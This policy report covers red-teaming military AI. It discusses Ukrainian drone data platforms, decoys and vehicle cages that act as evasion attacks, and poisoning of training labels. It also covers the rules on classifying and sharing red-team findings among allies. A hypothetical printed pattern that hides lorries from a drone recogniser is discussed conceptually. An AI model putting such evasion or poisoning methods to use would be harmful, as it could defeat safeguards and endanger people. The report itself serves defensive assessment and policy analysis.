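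Fibre-optic control overcomes jamming without AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands and the video as light, so there is no radio link to jam. But the drone has to carry a heavy reel, cannot fly further than the cable reaches, and may crash if the cable snags or breaks. In March 2026, SkyFall, a Ukrainian maker of fibre-optic drones, won the first phase of Drone Dominance, an American series of competitions for drone contracts, by a significant margin, according to Steckler and Winter-Levy.

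A red team would attack a fibre-optic drone's cable or deceive its pilot. Against a tracking drone, it would try to make the software lose the target, perhaps with smoke, or follow something that looks similar, such as a wreck beside the road. Under Bastian's rule for SABER, a crash after jamming is a conventional failure and a switch to the wreck is an AI failure. Most of the failures that Steckler and Winter-Levy describe would therefore fall outside SABER, but armies should expect more failures that SABER covers as they add AI to get round jammers.

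### Cages, decoys and darkness

Russian crews often fit their vehicles with cages, improvised armour or camouflage structures. CEPA, an American think tank, notes that an AI system trained on older pictures may no longer recognise such a vehicle as a tank. The crews presumably added the cages to stop explosives rather than to fool software, but the effect is the same as an evasion attack, and they didn't need a copy of the recognition system to achieve it. Retraining the system on pictures of the modified vehicles helps only until crews modify them again.

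Both armies also put out dummy vehicles and weapons. Unlike camouflage, a decoy makes a recogniser or a pilot report a target that isn't there. If it also deceives the person who labels the footage, the false label poisons the next model's training data.

Each tracking task needs its own training and evaluation, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard who uses the name Jack told Euromaidan Press in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. He said that spotting a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, from far away is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, as is tracking at night with a thermal camera rather than in daylight. People and vehicles make the task harder by moving. Ukrainian footage shows soldiers jumping aside and drivers swerving, according to *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, a report by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

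### What the published figures measure

Ukraine and its suppliers have published some impressive numbers about their drones and AI.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time | Ukraine's defence ministry, 2026 | How the ministry counted the targets; how many false alarms there were |
| About 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025 | Ukrainian strike records, reported in March 2026 | The number of launches; how many drones used AI |
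| A system can automate 95% of the process of intercepting a drone | A company in Ukraine's Brave1 programme, reported by the ministry in 2026 | How often the interceptor hits |

The 70 per cent figure comes closest to measuring robustness, because the software was analysing real video of an enemy who was trying to hide. The ministry says the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. But calculating a percentage of "all" targets requires knowing how many there were. If the ministry compared the software with human analysts, a tank that both missed would be left out of the total.

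As with the missile detector, an average can hide a serious weakness. In an invented example, analysts find 90 tanks in a month's video, 60 plain and 30 with cages. The software finds 54 of the plain tanks and 9 of the caged ones, or 70 per cent overall. If the Russians then fit cages to every tank, the software will find only 30 per cent of them.

The count of 820,000 strikes reported in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) is not a success rate, which depends on how many drones were launched. The rate would be half if 1.64 million were launched, but only a fifth if 4.1 million were. The 95 per cent figure is a seller's claim about how much of the work an interceptor can do automatically, and an interceptor could meet it and still miss most of its targets.

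Steckler and Winter-Levy write that success rates are improving rapidly as developers add computer vision. This is plausible because tracking removes the most common cause of failure. But a fair test of its effect would compare similar drones with and without tracking, flown by similar pilots on the same part of the front in the same week. If the best units get the new drones first, a before-and-after comparison will overstate the software's effect, because some of the improvement will come from the pilots' skill.

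### Training on footage that stays in Ukraine

Ukraine opened its data to its own companies before opening it to its allies. In January 2026, Brave1, the state's defence innovation cluster, launched the Dataroom, a secure computing environment where Ukrainian companies can train and test AI models, as Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*. Brave1 built it with two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American company Palantir. The Dataroom holds daylight and thermal images of aerial targets, taken with different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. Its main purpose is to help interceptor drones find and hit Shaheds. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access.

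On 12 March 2026, the Ukrainian cabinet approved what Interfax-Ukraine describes as an experimental project to give partners access to battlefield data without direct access to sensitive databases. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for such data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). The platform, now called Avengers Labs, holds about 5 million labelled video frames, most of them from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information.

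A company that wants to use Avengers Labs applies to the defence ministry, which checks it for sanctions and for owners, managers or businesses connected with Russia. Approved companies sign a licence. Their developers send training and validation code to the platform, which runs it on the footage, but they cannot copy or extract the data. The ministry can change or withdraw a company's permissions. The company presumably keeps the trained model, since the arrangement would otherwise be of little use to it.

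Validation code makes the platform useful for testing as well as training. A developer could train a recogniser on frames recorded up to June and test it on frames from July to see how quickly it goes out of date. It could also score the recogniser separately on plain and caged tanks. If the ministry allows such code, the developer could use its knowledge of the model's inner workings to compute an evasion attack on the model with real battlefield pictures. It is not publicly known whether any company has done this.

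Recorded video can test whether a model recognises a tank, but not whether a drone would have hit it, because the footage stays the same whatever the software does. In a real attack, the camera's view changes when the drone turns, and a driver who notices the drone may swerve.

Developers may also find it hard to check footage they cannot take away. Several told Euromaidan Press that the quality of battlefield data is very uneven, and one said good labels matter far more than a good model. Ukraine's restrictions protect its soldiers, but they also make allies rely more on Ukrainian staff to notice mislabelled or poisoned frames.

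### Britain gets access

Britain was the first foreign country to join Avengers Labs. Britain and Ukraine had agreed in June 2025 to send front-line technology data to British drone factories, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). On 24 August 2026, they signed a wider partnership on AI. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that British companies and researchers may use the battlefield data to train and test AI systems.

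The text of the agreement, the UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, commits the two governments to work together on models, secure data and "joint assurance", which means establishing together that a system is reliable enough to use. It also covers academic research on assurance and cyber security. The two countries may share the results with trusted allies if both agree. This is unusually direct official language about checking military AI together, and joint assurance could well include red-teaming. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not describe any tests.

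The first projects include a sensor that uses buried fibre-optic cables and AI to detect intruders near a military base, and research on low-power AI chips for drones, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

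In September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. It was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the Ukrainians anonymise the data and delay its release to protect people who are still fighting. The British proposals therefore address the main cause of drone failure, but with data that may be out of date. The length of the delay does not appear to be public.

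Footage also reaches developers in other ways. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence planned to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine. Livingstone notes that Ukraine had also shared training data with allies before Britain joined the platform.

### Labelled pictures and records of failure

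A labelled frame is a picture with a box around an object and a word such as "tank". With enough of them, a British company can train a model to recognise Russian tanks. A record of failure would describe one flight: the drone and its software version, the recogniser's output for each frame, the radio signal strength, the weather, what the enemy and the pilot did, and the likely cause. A British red team could use this record to recreate the attack and try it on a British drone.

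The first kind of data is hard to turn into the second. An FPV drone that loses its link stops sending video, and if it crashes behind enemy lines, any record on board is lost too. An archive of drone video therefore probably contains too few failed flights. A model trained on it may learn much less about tanks that escaped than about tanks that drones reached.

On the public record, allies mainly receive access to labelled pictures. They get information about failures in smaller amounts and through separate channels.

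| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave1 Dataroom | Pictures of aerial targets; companies' models | Trained and checked models | Brave1 and its Ukrainian state partners |
| Avengers Labs | Labelled frames, mostly from DELTA; partners' code | Trained models, but no footage | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| German data agreement | Combat data on German weapons; DELTA data | Analysis of the weapons' use; data for AI models | The two defence ministries |
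| Test in Ukraine | Foreign companies' equipment | Comments from front-line users | Brave1 |
| JATEC | Ukrainian experts' experience | NATO studies, advice and training | NATO, with Ukrainian staff |

Germany's agreement comes closest to giving a government records of how its own weapons performed. Under a memorandum of April 2026, Germany and Ukraine are to analyse the use of two German howitzers, the PzH 2000 and RCH 155, and the IRIS-T air defence system (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange*). Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said this would make the weapons more effective and improve tactics (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine and Germany agree to exchange battlefield data*, 2026). The Polish research institute OSW (2026) describes plans for a joint system to do the analysis.

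The same method could work for an AI-enabled drone. If German software lost its target whenever smoke crossed the road, the maker could find the pattern in combat records and try to reproduce it. But the memorandum names artillery and air defence weapons, and the office of the President of Ukraine says the arrangement establishes an intent to create a framework for exchanging data. How much data Germany has received since April is not public.

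Test in Ukraine, which Brave1 launched in 2025, is closer to a red-team test. CEPA reports that foreign developers can test drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to real combat and get direct feedback from front-line users. A company whose drone loses its target near a Russian jammer might learn more quickly from that failure than from simulation. But front-line units don't control what the enemy does, and may not know what caused a failure. The feedback goes to the developer, and CEPA does not mention any right for the developer's government to see it. As with DIANA's test centres, allies might use the same service without learning one another's results.

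### From the front to NATO exercises

The NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC), which opened in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025, has the broader job of collecting civilian and military lessons from the war for both Ukraine and the alliance. It is part of NATO's command structure. By early 2026 it had 20 Ukrainian experts, according to JATEC's *From Frontline Reality to Alliance Readiness* (2026). They help turn front-line experience into doctrine, training and advice on equipment.

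JATEC and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command it belongs to, ran three innovation challenges in 2025, on guided aerial bombs, fibre-optic FPV drones and medical evacuation. Ukrainian jurors gave competitors immediate feedback on their proposals. This feedback helps NATO choose ideas that might work at the front, but it does not test them. None of the challenges was specifically about attacking AI.

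JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre* reports that the Ukrainian Navy led the opposing force at REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger in 2025, two linked NATO exercises with uncrewed vessels. This is more useful to a red team than a video archive, because an opponent with recent combat experience can react to what an allied vessel does. The organisers could also share what that opponent did without handing over a file about any Ukrainian weapon. It is not clear whether the Ukrainians attacked the vessels' AI or only outmanoeuvred the people operating them. JATEC was also helping to develop opposing forces for other NATO exercises in 2026.

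Colonel Valerii Vyshnivskyi, the senior Ukrainian representative at JATEC, sees the centre as a place to "stress test" and validate technologies safely. The studies it has described in public are too general to show whether it has already done this with AI systems, though NATO may circulate more detailed ones among its members. In early 2026 the centre still had limited resources and planned to reach its next level of readiness that summer.

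### One war, and a seller's interest

Evidence from Ukraine comes from a war with one enemy in one region, so a system that scores well there may not do so against Chinese landing craft or different jammers. Vyshnivskyi warns that not every battlefield observation transfers directly. Allies can probably reuse the test methods more safely than the scores. For example, testing plain and modified vehicles separately would be useful anywhere.

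The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The trade site cUAS Hub reports that drone designs in Ukraine change about every six weeks. Vyshnivskyi wants NATO to adapt in months or sometimes weeks rather than years. If Ukraine took two months to release a failure report, the drone, the jammer and the tactics might all have changed by then. The report would still help an ally understand how that kind of system fails, but it would be a poor guide to whether the current version is safe to use.

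Reporting is also selective. A ministry at war has good reason to publicise strikes and keep quiet about a Russian countermeasure that works, since Russia would use it more if it knew. Companies also have a reason not to disclose weaknesses, because they want sales. A weakness may therefore be missing from the public record because it is serious.

Ukraine also uses its data to bargain. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that partners have more reason to keep cooperating if they can't take the footage home and must return to Ukraine's platform to train on new material. They acknowledge that the data loses value as the war changes, that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own, and that artificial training data is improving. They still expect Ukraine's advantage to last for some time, because American and Israeli footage comes largely from fighting weaker opponents.

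Ukraine's partners are already giving something in return. Germany is helping to pay for DELTA and other digital projects from 2026 to 2028, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Germany’s Defence Ministries agree on long-term partnership in digitalisation*. Britain offered its universities and technology companies, and let the missile maker MBDA release classified information about the British components of the SCALP missile so that Ukraine can assemble it. DroneXL (2026) treats this clearance as part of what Britain gave in return for the data, although the British government says only that the deal came after the clearance.

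The bargaining extends to what models have learned from the war. In October 2026, Denariez (2026), in *Ukraine*, pointed out that a clause in the rules of a British competition determines who will own this knowledge. Ownership matters for testing because an attack developed against one model can also work on another. If the owner of a recognition model trained on Ukrainian footage let a third country attack it, that country might find a pattern that also works on Ukrainian drones.

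Ukraine relies on German air defences and may buy a British drone, so it has good reason to tell their makers about any failures. It has less reason to tell the other 30 members of NATO, particularly if a drone that Ukrainian soldiers will fly the next day has the same weakness.

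## Who is allowed to read a red-team report on an ally's AI?

A government that wants to tell an ally how an AI system fails must first check whether its own rules allow it. In the United States, that depends largely on who produced the information and which country would receive it.

In a hypothetical case, a US Army laboratory spends a month attacking the image-recognition model on an American reconnaissance drone that Norway also flies. With full access to the model, the red team computes a pattern that often hides a lorry when printed and laid on its roof. The model finds 92 of 100 plain lorries but only 31 of 100 with the pattern. Norway wants a copy of the army's report, which contains the pattern, 2,000 test pictures (300 of them from British thermal cameras) and a chapter on how an enemy could use the weakness to move missile launchers undetected.

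### Levels, caveats and owners

US officials classify information by the damage they would expect if it leaked. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. Executive Order 13526, which sets out this system, lets officials classify information about the vulnerabilities of national security systems. But under the text in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Officials also may not classify a poor test score merely because it is embarrassing.

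Officials use markings separate from the classification level to show which foreigners may read a document. NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", keeps a document from every foreign government unless a disclosure official approves an exception. REL TO, or "releasable to", comes before a list of countries, so "REL TO USA, GBR, NOR" would let Britain and Norway read the document. The Pentagon's guidance page *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, on sensitive but unclassified documents, advises staff to consider REL TO before they use NOFORN.

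Pentagon rules allow the NOFORN marking, which bars release to foreigners, on non-intelligence information in only three exceptional cases and encourage a plain "SECRET" instead, as Radin (2022) points out in *How Should the U.S. Military Share Secrets?* A plain marking on a red-team report about a weapon doesn't entitle Norway to read it, but it leaves the decision open. Intelligence has its own release rules, and guidance from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, does not apply to classified military information. If the army quotes an intercepted message about what an enemy knows of the drone, the intelligence rules also apply and may make that chapter NOFORN, so it would be better to put the message in a separate annex.

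American authors also mark each paragraph. In the Pentagon inspector general's review of information sharing, *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025), most paragraphs begin with "(U)" for unclassified or "(CUI)" for controlled unclassified information, and the public copy has blanks where officials removed controlled passages. Marking each paragraph allows officials to release part of a report.

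The organisation that produced a piece of information controls who else receives it. The Pentagon directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) lets officials approve the release only of information from their own part of the department. To pass on a foreign government's secrets, they need its written consent, and to pass on information that several countries produced together, they need every party's agreement. The army could not give Norway the 300 British pictures without asking Britain, and Norway could not forward the report to Poland without asking the United States.

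Britain and Australia have similar systems with different labels. Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and marks some documents "UK EYES ONLY". It dropped its Confidential level in 2014, so British and American officials need an agreed equivalent for material at that level. Australia has a PROTECTED level below SECRET. Its AUSTEO caveat limits a document to Australian citizens, and its AGAO caveat lets certain agencies show material to staff on secondment from Five Eyes countries. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) proposed a similar arrangement for the United States, which would lift NOFORN entirely for Five Eyes representatives who work inside US intelligence agencies.

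NATO has four classified levels, from NATO RESTRICTED to COSMIC TOP SECRET. NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* binds member countries and the alliance's own commands and agencies. In a 1997 agreement, members also promised not to pass NATO information to outsiders without the originator's consent. If the United States submitted the army's report to NATO, cleared staff in all 32 countries could read it if they needed it for their work, but Australia and New Zealand would need a separate release.

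### Five tests and a disclosure officer

American policy on sharing military secrets goes back to a Nixon administration decision of 1971. The National Disclosure Policy, which puts it into practice, is not public, but the 1992 directive lists its five tests. The Pentagon has since revised the directive, so some details may have changed. Applied to Norway's request, the tests are roughly these:

1. Release must fit US foreign policy towards the recipient. Norway is a treaty ally, so this is easy.
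2. US military security must permit it. Officials would have to consider what would happen to American drones if the pattern leaked from Oslo.
3. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States must gain at least as much as it gives. Norway might offer its own results from testing the drone in snow.
5. Officials may release only what the purpose requires. If Norway wants to know whether its patrols can trust the drone, it may need the score but not the pattern.

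Radin criticises the fourth test for treating each disclosure as a trade, when the benefit is often a better overall relationship. The test is especially awkward for red-team findings, because an ally with few testers may have the most to gain from them but little to offer in return.

A foreign disclosure officer applies the tests. Radin notes that American officers need foreign disclosure approval before they give documents even to Britain or Australia, including when senior leaders have ordered the cooperation. The disclosure officer first looks for an existing policy or an earlier decision that covers the request. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that this search can take from a few days to a year. The study mainly covers arms sales, but the same officers and policies deal with classified reports and briefings.

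The officer also checks the highest level that the policy allows for that country and category of information. Equipment in production or service is one category and applied research is another. The army's finding is in the first because the drone is in service. A test of the same pattern a year earlier, on an experimental model, would have counted as research, and Norway's limit might have been different.

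If the request exceeds the limits, it goes to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose members come from the State Department, the intelligence agencies, the armed services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has ten working days to consider it. After approval, Norway has to confirm in writing that its readers have the right clearances, and the report travels through official channels between the two governments. The officer records the decision, including the reasons for any refusal.

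All this assumes that Norway knows what to ask for. The 1992 directive forbids officials from suggesting that classified material might be available before somebody has approved its release. They should also, where practical, remove references to unreleasable documents from anything they hand over. So Norway might never learn that the army had tested the drone. Radin calls the general problem a "Catch-22" because officials cannot reveal enough to explain why closer cooperation would be useful.

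A country still deciding whether to buy the drone would not receive the pattern, because the directive requires officials to withhold specific weaknesses to countermeasures until the sale is complete. The rules are looser during actual or imminent fighting, when a senior US commander may give an ally taking part in the operation information up to Top Secret, if the combined operation requires it, and notify Washington.

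### Dividing the report into layers

Norway does not need all of the army's report. The table divides it into six layers and suggests the widest readership for each. No government appears to have published a rule for dividing AI test reports in this way, and officials could reasonably divide the report differently.

| Layer | In the example | Widest likely readership | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Printed patterns can hide vehicles from some drone recognisers | Public, without the drone's name | Researchers have already published such attacks |
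| Class | This drone's daylight recogniser is open to an evasion attack | NATO | Allies can check for similar weaknesses; an enemy would still have to find a pattern |
| Severity | Detection falls from 92 to 31 lorries in 100 | Five Eyes, plus Norway | An enemy could judge whether the attack is worth the effort |
| Data that reproduce it | The pattern and 2,000 pictures | Named governments that fly the drone or a related model | The pattern is ready to use |
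| Details of the model | The model file and training data | No foreign government by default | They would help someone compute many new attacks |
| Effect on missions | Routes on which launchers could move unseen | Nobody abroad, except allied commanders in a joint operation | It reveals plans as well as weaknesses |

The most secret layers are not necessarily the most useful. A Norwegian commander can act on one sentence, "Do not rely on the recogniser alone to declare a road clear of lorries," without seeing the pattern, the score or the launcher routes. Norwegian engineers, however, need the pattern to check whether their latest software has the weakness and whether a repair works.

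Alliance membership is at best a rough guide to which countries need a finding. In the example, New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but does not fly the drone, while Norway flies it but is not a member. A list of countries that use the equipment would be better, although drawing one up takes more work than choosing a standard marking.

The Pentagon is trying to build networks that could automatically control who sees each layer of a report. Under "data-centric" security, each piece of information carries its own label, and the system checks whether the reader is allowed to see it before opening it. A Norwegian and an Australian could open the same report and see different pages. But the inspector general found in July 2025 that the department still shared secrets with partners over separate networks, and that the new approach might not comply with the department's own rules on foreign sharing.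 The department had agreed to write standards for the labels but had not finished them.

### The example can be the attack

A description of an ordinary software flaw can often leave out the code that exploits it. This is harder with the army's pattern, because a reader could photograph the page, enlarge the image and print it, and even an imperfect copy might work as an attack. Blacking out the picture protects the drone but prevents an ally from reproducing the test.

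The army could get around this with a visual release, which would let Norwegian engineers watch the attack without taking the pattern home. The letter that sets out a disclosure officer's authority specifies whether a release may be oral, visual or documentary. Alternatively, Norway could send its current software to the American laboratory and receive only a score, though Norway, and perhaps the manufacturer, would have to trust the Americans with the software.

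Attacks can transfer between related models, so others besides the drone's owner are at risk. If the drone's recogniser was built from a free online model, a pattern tested only on the free model might also hide lorries from the drone. Publishing that test could then expose the drone, but classifying it would leave the free model's other users, including other allies, without a warning.

Retraining creates the opposite problem, since a finding may stop being true long before its classification expires. US classifiers set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot settle on an earlier one, the usual period is ten years, with a maximum of 25. If the drone's owner updates the recogniser every month, a report that takes a year to clear will describe a model twelve versions old. The army could state the software version on each result and schedule a review for when that version leaves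 service. It should test the pattern on the new version before lowering the classification, because retraining does not always remove a weakness.

The government may not own everything in the report. A contractor that built the recogniser with its own money may have given the army only limited rights to the model file and training methods. The disclosure officer could then find no security objection to release and still need the contractor's permission. The contractor might refuse because the Norwegian testers also advise a rival manufacturer. The army can usually avoid needing permission by describing how the model behaved and leaving out how it works.

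### Export licences and the AUKUS exemption

Unclassified findings may still be subject to export control. The US arms export rules, known as ITAR, cover military equipment and technical data about it. A contractor would normally need a State Department licence to email the pattern to a Norwegian company, or to show it to a Norwegian visitor in Texas. General research that is already public is exempt, which helps with the first layer but not with the pattern.

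Since 1 September 2024, an exemption has allowed approved companies and government bodies in Australia, Britain and the United States to exchange most controlled military goods and data without individual licences. Some technologies are excluded, so the contractor would have to check the drone and its software against the list of exclusions. If both sides qualified, the contractor could send unclassified test data to a British partner far more easily than to a Norwegian one. Canada has an older exemption, while New Zealand and most of NATO have nothing so broad.

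The exemption replaces the licence, but a British company still needs disclosure approval to receive a Secret report, and the report's originator controls where it goes next. While Australia's matching bill was before a Senate committee, InnovationAus reported that it would create a "licence-free environment" among the three partners but make it harder for Australian companies and researchers to work with other countries. An Australian laboratory might find it harder to share an attack with Germany, for example, while sharing it with Britain became easier.

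The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney described AUKUS as a third attempt to loosen American export controls for trusted allies, after a treaty in 2012 and Australia's entry into a shared defence industrial base in 2017. In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that a complicated set of rules still hindered the partnership. Salem (2026), in *State Dept*, reports that DiNanno compared these rules to a "fishing knot" that would take both new regulations and new laws to undo.

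### Repair the flaw or keep it secret?

An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to spy. The United States makes this choice through a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, covers new and not publicly known vulnerabilities in "information systems and technologies". The charter's main priority is to protect the public, the internet's core and the US economy by disclosing these vulnerabilities.

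Agencies with different interests meet to weigh each case. They consider how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, how much damage the flaw could do, and how useful it is for intelligence or military operations. They can also choose an option between publication and silence, such as telling allied governments at a classified level. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, described a similar process in 2018. The British process starts from a presumption of disclosure, but it doesn't cover flaws that a partner country has already assessed and shared.

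It is unclear whether the American process covers the army's pattern. A recogniser is an information technology, and a weakness that makes it fail could count as a vulnerability. But the charter's purpose statement does not mention AI models, and it was written with software makers and internet users in mind. The process would better fit a flaw in the drone's update server, especially if banks use the same server software. The public has little at stake in a pattern that fools one military recogniser, and the army would probably handle it through its own command and the disclosure rules.

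If the United States discovered on its own that a pattern defeats a recogniser used only on Norwegian drones, the charter's domestic priorities would give it little reason to tell Norway, though the charter would allow a classified warning to allies. The charter also lets agencies keep a vulnerability out of the normal review when an agreement with a partner or a sensitive operation restricts it. The United States would have reason to warn Norway out of friendship, and out of self-interest if American troops relied on Norwegian video, but an agency that expected Russia to use a related recogniser might prefer to keep the pattern secret. It is not publicly known whether the United States has ever faced this choice over an ally's AI.

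A newer American scheme also focuses on ordinary software. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes it as a voluntary partnership with industry that uses advanced AI to find, confirm and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse is for software flaws discovered by AI. Flaws in an AI model fall outside that category unless they lie in the surrounding software.

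In 2023, MITRE's Christina Liaghati called for a channel better suited to AI, telling DefenseScoop that NATO needed protected sharing of threat information. MITRE's 2024 incident-sharing project serves companies, but it is not publicly known whether NATO has adopted its own channel.

Such a channel could carry the upper layers of the army's report fairly safely. The statement "A printed pattern cut vehicle detection by about two-thirds" would help other owners decide what to test without identifying the drone. The pattern itself would still have to go from government to government.

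### Too secret for the coalition?

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a finding is easy to exploit and hard to fix, and it gets stronger with each additional recipient. For illustration, if each foreign government independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the finding in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent with the four other Five Eyes countries and 47 per cent with the 31 other NATO members. The real risks are unknown and certainly unequal, but the difference explains why a smaller group can be given more detail.

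State Department officials told GAO that speeding up release decisions could be dangerous, because it is hard to do without weakening the checks. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security said in an interview for *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) that an enemy who cannot break into American systems might obtain the same information from an ally with weaker ones. He also warned that releases that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. An enemy could use a list of AI test scores by vehicle type, height and weather to decide where to concentrate its attacks.

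Current and former officials have complained for years that the United States withholds too much from its allies. Australia's chief defence scientist, Tanya Monro, said that red tape was strangling AUKUS and blamed the habit of giving allies the NOFORN treatment, according to the Washington Examiner's *US officials ‘strangling’ strategic partnership, Australia warns*. Byman (2025) likewise finds that the US often defaults to NOFORN for intelligence that would not expose highly sensitive sources or methods. The Strategist's *US–Australia information sharing* calls the problem a "self-inflicted Achilles' heel" and says the last major reform was more than two decades ago.

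The Pentagon now accepts part of this criticism. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures led to incorrect classifications that "impede interoperability" and trapped vital data. According to Lawrence, an Air Force notice in August had reported frequent over-classification and high error rates. Department of War OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command’s Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) could add detail, but the report and its six recommendations are classified, and there is no redacted version.

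GAO's evidence is more favourable to the system. Officials estimated that more than 70 per cent of arms-sale cases continue earlier sales and go through under existing policy, and that fewer than 10 per cent are delayed in the first stage. GAO did not independently check these figures. They are also a poor guide to the army's report, because the delays usually involve new technology, for which there is no precedent. GAO's examples of specialised reviews cover stealth, secure communications, night vision, satellite navigation and missiles, but not AI.

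Urgency can speed up reviews. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, officials took only weeks to finish some reviews that would normally have taken a year, and finished a few in hours, by working overtime and setting aside other countries' requests. The Navy alone estimated that it was short of 126 full-time staff for this work, and some disclosure officers move to another post just as they become proficient. A red-team report on an allied drone would have to compete with billions of dollars of arms sales for these people's time.

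Congress tried to give AUKUS special treatment in December 2023. Under a provision in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, it ordered the Pentagon to plan for a handling caveat specific to the partnership, less use of NOFORN, and possibly more disclosure officers. It also asked for regular updates on any "anticipatory disclosure policy" for Australia and Britain. Such a policy settles in advance what a group of countries may receive. For AI findings, it could let disclosure officers send the class and severity of an attack to both countries at once and review only the attack pattern case by case.

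The broader reforms began with an executive order on arms sales in April 2025. In November 2025, the department began a one-year plan with 33 actions, including common measures of delay and a senior group to resolve stuck cases. It had completed 26 by May 2026 and expected to finish by November. The Department of War's *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise to Improve Efficiency* (2025), a memo also from November 2025, aimed to arm allies faster so they could carry more of the burden. These changes mainly concern equipment sales. They may shorten the wait for test reports, but they do not create a separate route for them.

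Feinberg's October 2026 memo also orders a small trial, within six months, of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now make with old software. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in late November that the rollout had begun.

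ACME could make the paragraph-by-paragraph marking of a long test report faster and more consistent. Wallin worries that an automated system could also make mistakes faster, with nobody noticing before the information reaches an ally. The army's report would be a difficult test case because the most dangerous thing in it is a picture that may look like coloured noise. A classifier that judged the page by its words could let the picture through.

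## May a buyer attack-test an AI-enabled weapon made in the United States?

A government that cannot get the American red-team report on a weapon may want to attack-test the weapon itself. The standard US terms for government arms sales do not mention testing, reverse engineering or source code. They appear to let a buyer's own staff try to fool a weapon from the outside, for instance with decoys, but the buyer needs American consent to alter the weapon or copy its AI model. In the best-documented case, the F-35 fighter, the United States refused its closest allies access to the source code.

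### Two ways to buy

In a Foreign Military Sale, the buyer deals with the US government, which supplies the weapon from its own stocks or orders it from a manufacturer. The buyer normally sends a letter of request, and the government replies with a signed Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA), according to DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms And Conditions* (2024), a chapter of the Pentagon's textbook on arms sales. In a direct commercial sale, the buyer negotiates with the manufacturer, which needs an export licence from the State Department.

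A commercial buyer can ask the manufacturer for any test rights, but the manufacturer can grant only what the US government allows. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a legal note on US arms export rules, warns that helping foreigners troubleshoot a targeting algorithm may count as a "defense service" even if no one transfers a file. An American engineer might therefore need approval before explaining on a video call why a weapon had attacked a decoy.

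DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages government-to-government arms sales, publishes the terms for them in *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*. Buyers may use the weapons for purposes such as self-defence, internal security and collective defence. Testing is not on the list, but an army has to practise with a weapon before using it in self-defence, so it would be odd to read the list as a ban on trials. The table gives an interpretation of how the terms apply to what a red team might want to do, and a US official could take a stricter view.

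| What the buyer wants to do | Position under the standard terms |
|---|---|
| Have its own staff try decoys, jamming or printed patterns on its own range | Not mentioned, apparently allowed |
| Lend the weapon to a university or a private laboratory | Needs written US consent unless the testers are the buyer's agents |
| Alter the hardware or software, or copy the model | Needs US consent |
| Give the weapon or its technical documents to an ally for testing | Needs written US consent |
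| Take a disagreement about any of this to a tribunal | Barred; the two governments must settle it by consultation |

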